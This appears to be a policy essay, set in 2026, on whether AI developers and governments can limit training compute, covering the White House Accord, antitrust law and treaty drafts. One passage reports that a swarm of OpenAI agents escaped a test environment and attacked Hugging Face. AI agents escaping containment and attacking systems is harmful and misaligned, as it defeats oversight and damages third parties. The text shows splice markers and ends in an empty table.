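No American law limits how much compute a company may use to train models domestically, so in 2026 any limit had to come from the developers. In the second half of the year, their chief executives called for a slower pace, and six companies signed an accord on safety controls. They agreed to extensive checks, but none agreed to limit compute. A lawsuit filed in September showed how risky a written limit could be for them.

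### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if all its rivals did the same, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches. The blogger dismissed the pledge as one Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. ChinaTechNews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) quotes them describing an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter didn't bind their employers, but it suggests that people inside these companies saw the same collective action problem outside researchers had described.

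Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds joined the attack, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

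Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also stressed that pacing progress did not mean halting training. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would work best because it would cover those that refused to cooperate.

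Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. They and Amodei led four of the five developers that used the most compute; the fifth was Meta. Alberto points out in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators. Musk and Hassabis only expressed approval, which required very little of them.

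*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had been talking about safety for several weeks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed the talks at a briefing in Washington and compared them to decades of safety cooperation in aviation. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies were also planning an industry standards body, and that Altman reportedly told his staff they would have to create it without relying on the American government to lead. These reports mention safety standards but no limit on training. They also don't include Meta or SpaceXAI, which together used about a quarter of the five developers' compute.

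### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its text, which has four main commitments:

- controls to monitor what models can do and to stop them from hacking into systems
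- an internal team to make sure these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

None of this limits compute. A company could meet all four commitments while doubling the size of its training runs every few months.

The Accord covers the five largest users of compute, so it has most of the American signatories that a cap on training would need. It would be a much poorer basis for a limit on clusters, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign. Together they own about 35% of the world's AI compute, almost as much as Google and Meta combined. Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. No Chinese company signed either.

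Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing models. So each company can choose who examines it and how.

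The companies set deadlines at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still describes the Accord as nonbinding. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies have fallen behind on steps such as hiring an auditor, but the quality of the audits will be much harder to judge.

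### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposes five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.

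The other two principles would slow development directly. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. For the other, Amodei considers two possible rules, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The law could limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable or, as he prefers, forbid them to train or deploy models above certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

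The limit on ability that he prefers is closer to what people fear, and it doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, as a fixed limit on compute does. But a compute limit is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips. To check ability, they would need tests, which developers could dispute or prepare their models to fail. A developer also may not know how capable a model will be until it has trained it.

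Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and raise the limit as safety methods improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate to pass each threshold, starting with whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

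They would set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Because prediction improves smoothly as training compute grows, a minimum perplexity would indirectly cap compute. The compute cap would tighten automatically as better algorithms reached the same perplexity with fewer FLOP.

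But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also misses much of what later training adds. A developer can make a model far better at hacking by having it practise, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI has promised to publish its own perplexity over time, but its proposal doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

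The table compares the five documents.

| Document | What it would limit | Who is bound | Who checks | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | The pace of automated AI development | Nobody | Nobody | The signatories' employers |
| Amodei's first essay, 12 September | The rate of AI progress | Anthropic and later OpenAI, but only to admit evaluators | Embedded evaluators | Meta; Google and SpaceXAI only expressed support |
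| White House Accord, 29 September | Unsafe behaviour by models | Six companies, though not legally | Auditors that each company chooses | Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and all Chinese companies |
| Amodei's second essay, 30 November | Use of new models to build better ones; models without matching safeguards | Anthropic, by its own rules | Agencies and licensed auditors, if Congress agrees | Everyone else, until there is a law |
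| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November | Ability relative to people | OpenAI, but only to publish its perplexity | Not specified | Everyone else |

Amodei's second essay comes closest to a compute agreement, and it mentions a limit on compute only as the option he likes less.

### Steps that firms took alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some of their training. According to Holland & Knight, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended work on its next model and paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and Brockman later wrote that this had a "real competitive cost".

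Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to better protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research runs continued. Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard of safety rather than to any incident, and said it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

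WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, the delay used up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China. The report also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that pace held, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of a year as it used to make in 92. It would lose considerable ground to its rivals because of the delay, but would still be progressing faster than before.

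Anthropic also introduced a trial rule that requires it to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety and security research are exempt. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and needs each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by about 16%, while the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lengthen it by 67 to 100%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

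Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can verify the delay, since only the company knows the original date and will know when training starts. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in a filing of 26 October, before it began selling shares to the public. The filing is fairly good evidence that the delay was real, because a false statement in it could have legal consequences. It also means that Anthropic made no new sacrifice when it announced the delay in November.

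#### Whether rivals matched them

Developers copied one another's promises about evaluation much more readily than they copied pauses. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to evaluators within a day, and the Accord then extended a weaker version to four more companies. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month OpenAI paused its most capable models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, around the time Anthropic postponed its training run, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of commentary hostile to Amodei.

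Releases are imperfect evidence of racing, because companies trained these models weeks or months earlier. A rival could have released a finished model and postponed the next one without announcing it. But an unannounced delay wouldn't reassure anyone else. Altman and Brockman complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

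Evaluators could supply that information if companies gave them enough access. Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, so METR could estimate the company's pace. But thezvi concludes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who can see whether a training run has started could verify a pause, even if the company hid its algorithms from them.

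### Why an agreement among rivals is legally suspect

Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, but not for companies that slow down alone. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, which courts have read to mean only unreasonable restraints. To win a case, a plaintiff generally has to show that separate companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition.

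Some kinds of agreement are illegal outright, or *per se*. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or limit output can't defend themselves by arguing that they had good reasons or that prices stayed low. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits case by case. The plaintiff in a per se case mostly has to prove that the agreement existed, whereas a rule-of-reason case may depend on the agreement's effects, which can take years to argue.

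Agreements to limit output are usually in the first group because they raise prices as surely as agreeing on a price does, and a few sellers can arrange them more easily than many can. A cap on training runs restricts the production of better models, so a plaintiff could describe it as a limit on output or on innovation, as Holland & Knight warn.

The same number that makes an agreement look manageable makes it look suspicious to a regulator. The effective number of leading developers, about 4.5, comes from the sum of their squared shares of compute. American antitrust agencies use that sum to measure concentration when they review mergers, after multiplying it by 10,000. For the five developers, it comes to about 2,200, and the agencies' 2023 guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. (This is only a rough comparison, because the agencies normally use shares of sales and would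 have to count smaller developers too.)

A safety motive may not do much to protect an agreement from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. A 1969 case is even closer to AI pacing. The Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled without a trial. Their alleged agreement would have harmed the public, while a limit on dangerous AI might protect it, but both involve rivals agreeing to improve their products more slowly.

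Agreements about safety testing are much easier to defend under antitrust law than limits on compute. Competitors in many industries write common safety standards, and courts usually judge these by the rule of reason. The developers' 2026 commitments were mostly of this kind. A compute limit strong enough to work would have a quota for each company, inspections to detect cheating and some penalty for it. Cartels rely on the same three things, so a more effective limit would look more like a cartel.

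### The lawsuit and the administration's position

Within eight days of Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have required, and that subscribers therefore got less for their money.

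Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the executives' public statements. These include Amodei's statement that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Altman's reply that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs also point to the employees' letter as a sign that coordination began before September.

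The plaintiffs' case is narrower than the headlines suggested, because they do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The case also has two weaknesses. First, four executives publicly praising the same idea may not amount to an agreement, especially since Altman's only specific commitment was to admit evaluators. Second, the plaintiffs would have to show that subscribers lost something, even though Anthropic and Google both released new models in the following weeks.

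A federal class action filed in September would normally still be at the stage in December where the defendants are trying to have it dismissed. Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because a company that loses must pay three times the damages, which would be a very large sum given the number of subscribers. Company lawyers may therefore advise executives to avoid the precise promises that would make a slowdown credible.

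The Trump administration seems unlikely to remove this risk. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for broad protection from antitrust liability so that they could slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### Ways round the obstacle

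A law that limited compute directly would remove most of the problem. Companies wouldn't need to agree with one another, and the law would also bind those that preferred to race. Companies could lobby for it together without breaking antitrust law, because the Supreme Court has long held that they may jointly petition the government, even for rules that would hurt their competitors.

Congress may be more willing to pass one in 2027. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders have supported calls for AI legislation (Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). They disagree on how strict it should be. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Trump has dismissed calls to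 restrict AI and could veto either kind of bill.

Congress could instead exempt certain agreements from antitrust law. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce that law, could more quickly promise not to prosecute, but consumers could still sue for damages. A proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, reportedly part of the annual defence bill, would let companies share data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. Kitson's account suggests that it wouldn't protect a limit on training. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have questioned even a narrow waiver because it could strengthen the largest developers.

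Others doubt that companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues more mildly that existing law leaves developers more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests. The business lobby has no settled answer either. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce invited contributors to debate whether current law is enough.

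They are probably right about safety testing and wrong about compute. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees joint research ventures case-by-case review and can limit damages to the actual loss, though Holland & Knight consider its protection only partial. Developers could use it to study alignment together, but an agreement to do less research is almost the opposite of a research venture. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, but only if the president wants the agreement. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims.

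Companies could also slow down in parallel without agreeing to anything. Each would announce its own policy, let evaluators confirm that it complied, and watch what the others did. This is generally legal, and it is easier with five developers than with fifty because each can keep track of all the others. But a promise that depends on other companies, like the one Anthropic made in June, resembles an offer, and if rivals publicly accept it, a court may decide that they have made an agreement. The FTC has also taken action against companies that publicly invited rivals to restrain competition, even when nobody accepted.

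Under antitrust law, then, a developer can safely pause alone and hope that others will follow, but it takes a legal risk if it signs a contract that makes its pause conditional on theirs. Such a contract would do much more to protect it from losing its lead than pausing alone would.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics think Amodei's proposals would mainly benefit Anthropic. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out new competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing it by spreading fear. The American Conservative makes the same argument about the first essay, arguing that strict rules would leave the established developers as a cartel because large companies can afford audits and lawyers more easily than start-ups can.

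The magazine also questions how independent the evaluators are. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with such a large contract has a reason not to upset its client, just as cloud providers have a reason not to upset theirs. The usual remedy is for someone other than the client to choose or pay the inspector. The licensed auditors proposed in Amodei's second essay would partly do this if the government could withdraw their licences.

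Economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the debate over AI rules is public and most people are wary of the industry. This is only partly convincing, because public attention changed Anthropic's position on a draft bill only after a leak. The company had been promoting the bill in Congress when someone leaked it in October, and one of its lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state ones.

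The content of the proposals is better evidence than the motives of the people who made them. Amodei's rules would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they had spent billions of dollars. He also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for the harm they cause, and neither would be an obvious choice for a company seeking a law that suits it. The waiting period would most burden the company with the most capable model, which is often Anthropic.

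The rules would still protect the leaders in some ways. A new company would have to pay for audits and embedded evaluators just as it became a serious competitor. Making every developer wait 60 to 90 days after each advance would slow the leader somewhat, but it would also reduce the risk that a rival suddenly overtook it. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the second essay, but it is unclear whether investors expected the rules to help the company, because funds that track a major share index also had to buy the stock that day.

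A rule can reduce a real danger and also make its author richer. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei's proposals do a lot to control AI but nothing to control the officials who could stop it. A compute cap would give those officials less discretion, and so less room for favouritism, than a limit based on a model's abilities, because counting FLOP takes less judgement than deciding whether a model is safe enough. Since Amodei prefers limits on ability, it matters more who sets the thresholds and who pays the people checking them.

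## Whether two governments can agree where firms cannot

Antitrust law makes it risky for American developers to contract to slow down together, but it doesn't stop their government from signing a treaty. The United States and China could agree on a limit, and each could pass a law that binds every company in its country, including those that would have refused a contract. The negotiation would involve two governments instead of as many as 18 firms. But governments compete for military power as well as markets, and leaders who sign an agreement still have to win support for it at home.

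### What changes when states negotiate

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, shows how a state would bind its firms. The website accompanies a 2025 book from MIRI, which argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. Each state would promise not to do training runs above a limit or let anyone in its jurisdiction do them. Companies would not sign the treaty. A company that exceeded the limit would break its own country's law, and the other government would complain to that country's government rather than to the company.

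Firms that agree among themselves to limit compute can't retaliate against a violator without also hurting the firms that complied. A government could fine the violator, or order its landlords to disconnect its chips, without harming the others. Governments can also demand electricity records, send inspectors into buildings and prosecute people who lie to them. Obeying a law that limits compute raises no antitrust problem.

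The theory is also favourable to an agreement between the two states. In the repeated game described earlier, two parties need less patience to keep a limit than five or 18 do, and each can retaliate against the other without hurting anyone who complied.

Military rivalry could easily cancel this advantage. A government that falls behind may fear losing a war, which is a graver threat than a company's loss of customers. In the version of the game with an irreversible lead, an agreement between two parties fails if cheating has more than a 10% chance of bringing that lead, however patient they are. Some officials in both governments probably think the chance is higher. Both states also have armed forces and intelligence agencies that could train models in secret, and neither will want foreign inspectors near those agencies or forces.

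#### Winning support at home

In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game played at two tables. Negotiators look for terms that the other government will accept at one table and that their own legislature, officials and voters will accept at the other. A deal is possible only if some terms are acceptable at both. A leader may also break a sincere promise because the legislature refuses to ratify it.

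An American treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. A president can avoid the Senate by signing an executive agreement, but the next president can drop it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research, who thinks President Trump can deliver less of what he promises since his party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026. China's president, Xi Jinping, faces no comparable vote, so he can make promises more easily, but that doesn't help outsiders check whether China keeps them.

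Counting the United States as one party also overstates how united its government is. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Guo told CNA that Chinese officials see the infighting and "don't really know who they can talk to". The two governments may therefore contain four or five groups that can each block a deal, about as many as there are leading developers.

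#### Distrust

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, US-China relations were poor even by recent standards. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent sources of tension. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI from American companies. Prosecutors had charged a California mayor with acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government.

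The leaders still announced a relationship of "strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting and finds that they meant different things by the phrase. The White House presented it as a set of practical deals, and the Chinese government as a doctrine. Such vagueness helps leaders end a summit on good terms, but it would be dangerous in a compute agreement, because each side would later accuse the other of breaking a promise the other had never meant to make.

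The two governments can nonetheless restrain each other when both can see what is happening. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A month later, China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Both governments then suspended these measures under a trade truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. This is close to what the repeated game predicts for two parties, where one responds promptly and painfully to the other and both then return to cooperation. But both moves were public and easy to reverse, unlike a secret training run.

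### Five navies and two nuclear powers

Great powers have agreed before to limit the weapons they were racing to build. The table compares three such agreements: the Washington Naval Treaty and two nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, SALT I and START.

| Agreement | Parties | Time to negotiate | What it capped | What it left free | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
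| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 5 | 12 weeks | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers | Number of cruisers and submarines | Declarations and naval attachés |
| SALT I, 1972 | 2 | 2.5 years | Missile launchers | Warheads per missile, bombers | Satellites and other intelligence |
| START, 1991 | 2 | 9 years, on and off | Deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Warheads in storage | Satellites and inspectors |

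The five naval powers, the largest of the three groups, reached agreement fastest. But three cases are too few to prove much, and the naval powers had some advantages. Their fleets were public knowledge, and all five wanted to save money after the First World War. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's instructions to its delegates, so the Americans knew how far Japan would give way.

Fast negotiation matters more for compute than it did for missiles. The largest amount of compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months, so it would grow roughly 20-fold during talks as long as SALT I's. A cap that looked strict when talks began would be far below what both sides had built by the end. Negotiators would probably need to agree on a temporary freeze before they could settle anything else.

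#### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. These shares give an effective number of 4.1 parties, slightly fewer than the 4.5 for the five leading AI developers. The treaty also listed by name the ships each power had to scrap, as *If Anyone Builds It* notes. A compute agreement could list data centers in the same way, though trucks can move chips out of a data center overnight.

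The treaty stopped the battleship race, but naval construction moved to cruisers. The parties could build as many cruisers as they liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than eight inches. All five navies soon built ships right up to those limits. Britain, the United States and Japan did not cap their cruiser fleets until 1930, and France and Italy refused to join them.

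A cap on the size of a training run would invite something similar. A developer could do many runs just below the cap, or spend the compute on further training of models it already had. The draft by If Anyone Builds It covers the second with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on *post-training*, any training that follows a model's first main run. Developers could still use more compute to produce each answer, which can also improve results.

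Japan accepted a share that was 60% of the American one, and in return Britain and the United States promised to build no new fortifications on most of their Pacific islands. Many Japanese naval officers still considered the ratio a humiliation. In 1930, an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed through the cruiser limits. Japan then demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw. Under the treaty's terms, one country's withdrawal ended the treaty for everyone two years after the notice.

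If negotiators froze each country's total compute at its present share, China would get far worse terms than Japan did. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China, so China's allowance would be 14% of the American one, and Chinese negotiators would see that as a defeat. A cap on the compute used in a single training run would set the same limit for both countries. But American negotiators would see that as a defeat too, because it would cancel most of the American advantage in training compute, which the Institute for Progress puts at 16-fold.

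Nobody inspected the ships, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, so hiding one was almost impossible. Weight was much harder to judge from a distance, and Japan and Italy built cruisers well above 10,000 tons while declaring that they complied. Satellite analysts face the same difficulty with data centers, because they can easily find a building but have trouble measuring what is inside.

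#### SALT I and START

SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 land-based ones for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, with separate limits for submarines. Neither side admitted inspectors. Each counted the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide anything from them. Diplomats call this kind of monitoring *national technical means*. The draft from If Anyone Builds It uses the term more broadly, to include hacking and intercepting communications.

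SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could see. A silo is large and takes many months to build, but nobody could tell from above whether the missile inside carried one warhead or several. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile, and their stocks of strategic warheads grew by thousands during the 1970s while the number of launchers hardly changed. START later limited the warheads themselves, allowing each side 6,000 on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It required inspections, which SALT I had done without.

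Large data centers, like missile silos, take a long time to build and are visible from space, so the United States and China could limit the capacity of their largest sites fairly soon without admitting inspectors. But satellites can't show what the chips are computing, just as they can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Both countries would then have good reason to spread chips over smaller sites and work harder on algorithms, much as the superpowers added warheads to their missiles. A low cap on training would need something closer to START, which included on-site inspections.

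SALT I also shows that limits don't have to be equal if the parties are strong in different ways. The United States accepted fewer launchers because it had more warheads and bombers. But the Senate objected and asked for equal limits in any later treaty. American negotiators could perhaps offer China a similar trade on compute, such as a smaller share of chips but no restriction on electricity or on how many people use its models. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders would consider that fair.

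### The draft treaties

Researchers have written several detailed drafts of an agreement between governments. The drafts differ mostly in how much AI development they would stop and how many governments would run the system.

#### Two drafts from MIRI

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training between 10^22 and 10^24. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, and would add other states with unusual power or influence over AI development. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and their verification. Because the two countries trust each other so little, each would also check the other independently. Intelligence services would look for undeclared chips, and interviews and whistleblowers would help enforce the restrictions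 on research.

States that joined could get security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips, economic sanctions and visa bans, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if nothing else worked. Scher and colleagues expect these two countries to be able to bring in nearly everyone else. This seems right for countries that buy all their chips abroad. It is much less certain for Russia, which has little compute but can deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

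Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, under the agreement, the world would lose useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They say the agreement could also make some kinds of authoritarian rule easier, although they think racing ahead would be worse in this respect. They accept that no political will for it exists yet, and suggest building up to it in stages.

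Scher and colleagues think the draft agreement is worth the losses it would cause because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. A government that believed this would have a strong case for the draft, but one that put the chance at one in ten thousand would see a large, certain loss for very little benefit. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and AI-assisted weapons. But measures less restrictive than a cap of 10^24 FLOP might deal with several of those.

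The draft by If Anyone Builds It sets the same two thresholds but would be governed very differently. A 15-seat council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two years. Most decisions, including surprise inspections, would need only a majority, and no member would have a veto. The ten elected members could therefore order an inspection in the United States or China even if all five permanent members voted against it. Neither country has accepted a similar arrangement for its most important weapons.

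The choice between the drafts is partly a trade-off between getting the two great powers to sign and keeping other countries in the agreement. The great powers would accept the two-member council more easily, but everyone else might see it as a cartel. Smaller countries would be more willing to obey the larger council's rules because they would have helped to make them.

Both drafts have to deal with better algorithms, which make any fixed threshold weaker every year. Under the version from If Anyone Builds It, the agency's director could lower the threshold at once in an emergency, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is fast enough to be useful, but few senators would vote to let an international official make an American company's training run illegal overnight.

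#### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty. Developers could continue work above a compute threshold only under strict oversight, with audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models for danger, could pause a project if the risk was unacceptable. Governments would give up much less at the start, because training would continue as long as the audits found nothing alarming.

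Such an agreement depends heavily on tests that nobody yet knows how to make reliable. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that the British institute doesn't think current tests can certify a system as safe. A worrying result can also be hard to interpret. A model that answers difficult biology questions can't necessarily help an amateur make a weapon, so a developer told to stop could plausibly dispute the finding. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to work backwards from evidence that would persuade anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts can make a weapon with a model's help. But such trials would take time, and a pause might be needed before they finished.

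The institutes would also be judging their own countries' most valuable companies. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The firms it would oversee spend more than that on compute in a few hours. And since a national institute can order a pause only in its own country, the treaty would not constrain developers in countries that did not join.

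Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international oversight set the threshold where it would begin anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. One H100 running at half speed would take about 23 days to reach the lowest threshold and more than 600 years to reach the highest. Some of these proposals would move all training above a second threshold into a single international laboratory. That would leave only one frontier developer and end the race between developers, but the United States and China would have to share their most advanced work with each other, and governments would compete to control the laboratory.

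#### Belfield's institutions

Haydn Belfield's 2024 paper takes the nuclear system as its model. National regulators would set rules that grow stricter with training compute, and an international agency would check the regulators, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks nuclear programmes. A separate agreement would stop members from selling advanced chips to any country without a certified regulator. The United States and its allies would also build frontier AI together, in partnership with companies.

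This gives outsiders a practical reason to join, since they couldn't get chips otherwise. It would work well on a country like Malaysia, which can't make its own. But China has been losing access to the best chips since 2022, and it has responded mainly by making more of its own, smuggling in foreign ones and renting chips located abroad. A joint project among American allies could also look to Chinese leaders like an attempt to win the race, which would weaken the case for joining the agency.

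The nuclear record supports Belfield in part. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and If Anyone Builds It credits the treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left. The treaty survived those four cases, but whether a compute agreement could survive as many depends on how much harm a single outsider could do.

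| Proposal | Effect on large training runs | Who decides | Main pressure on those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
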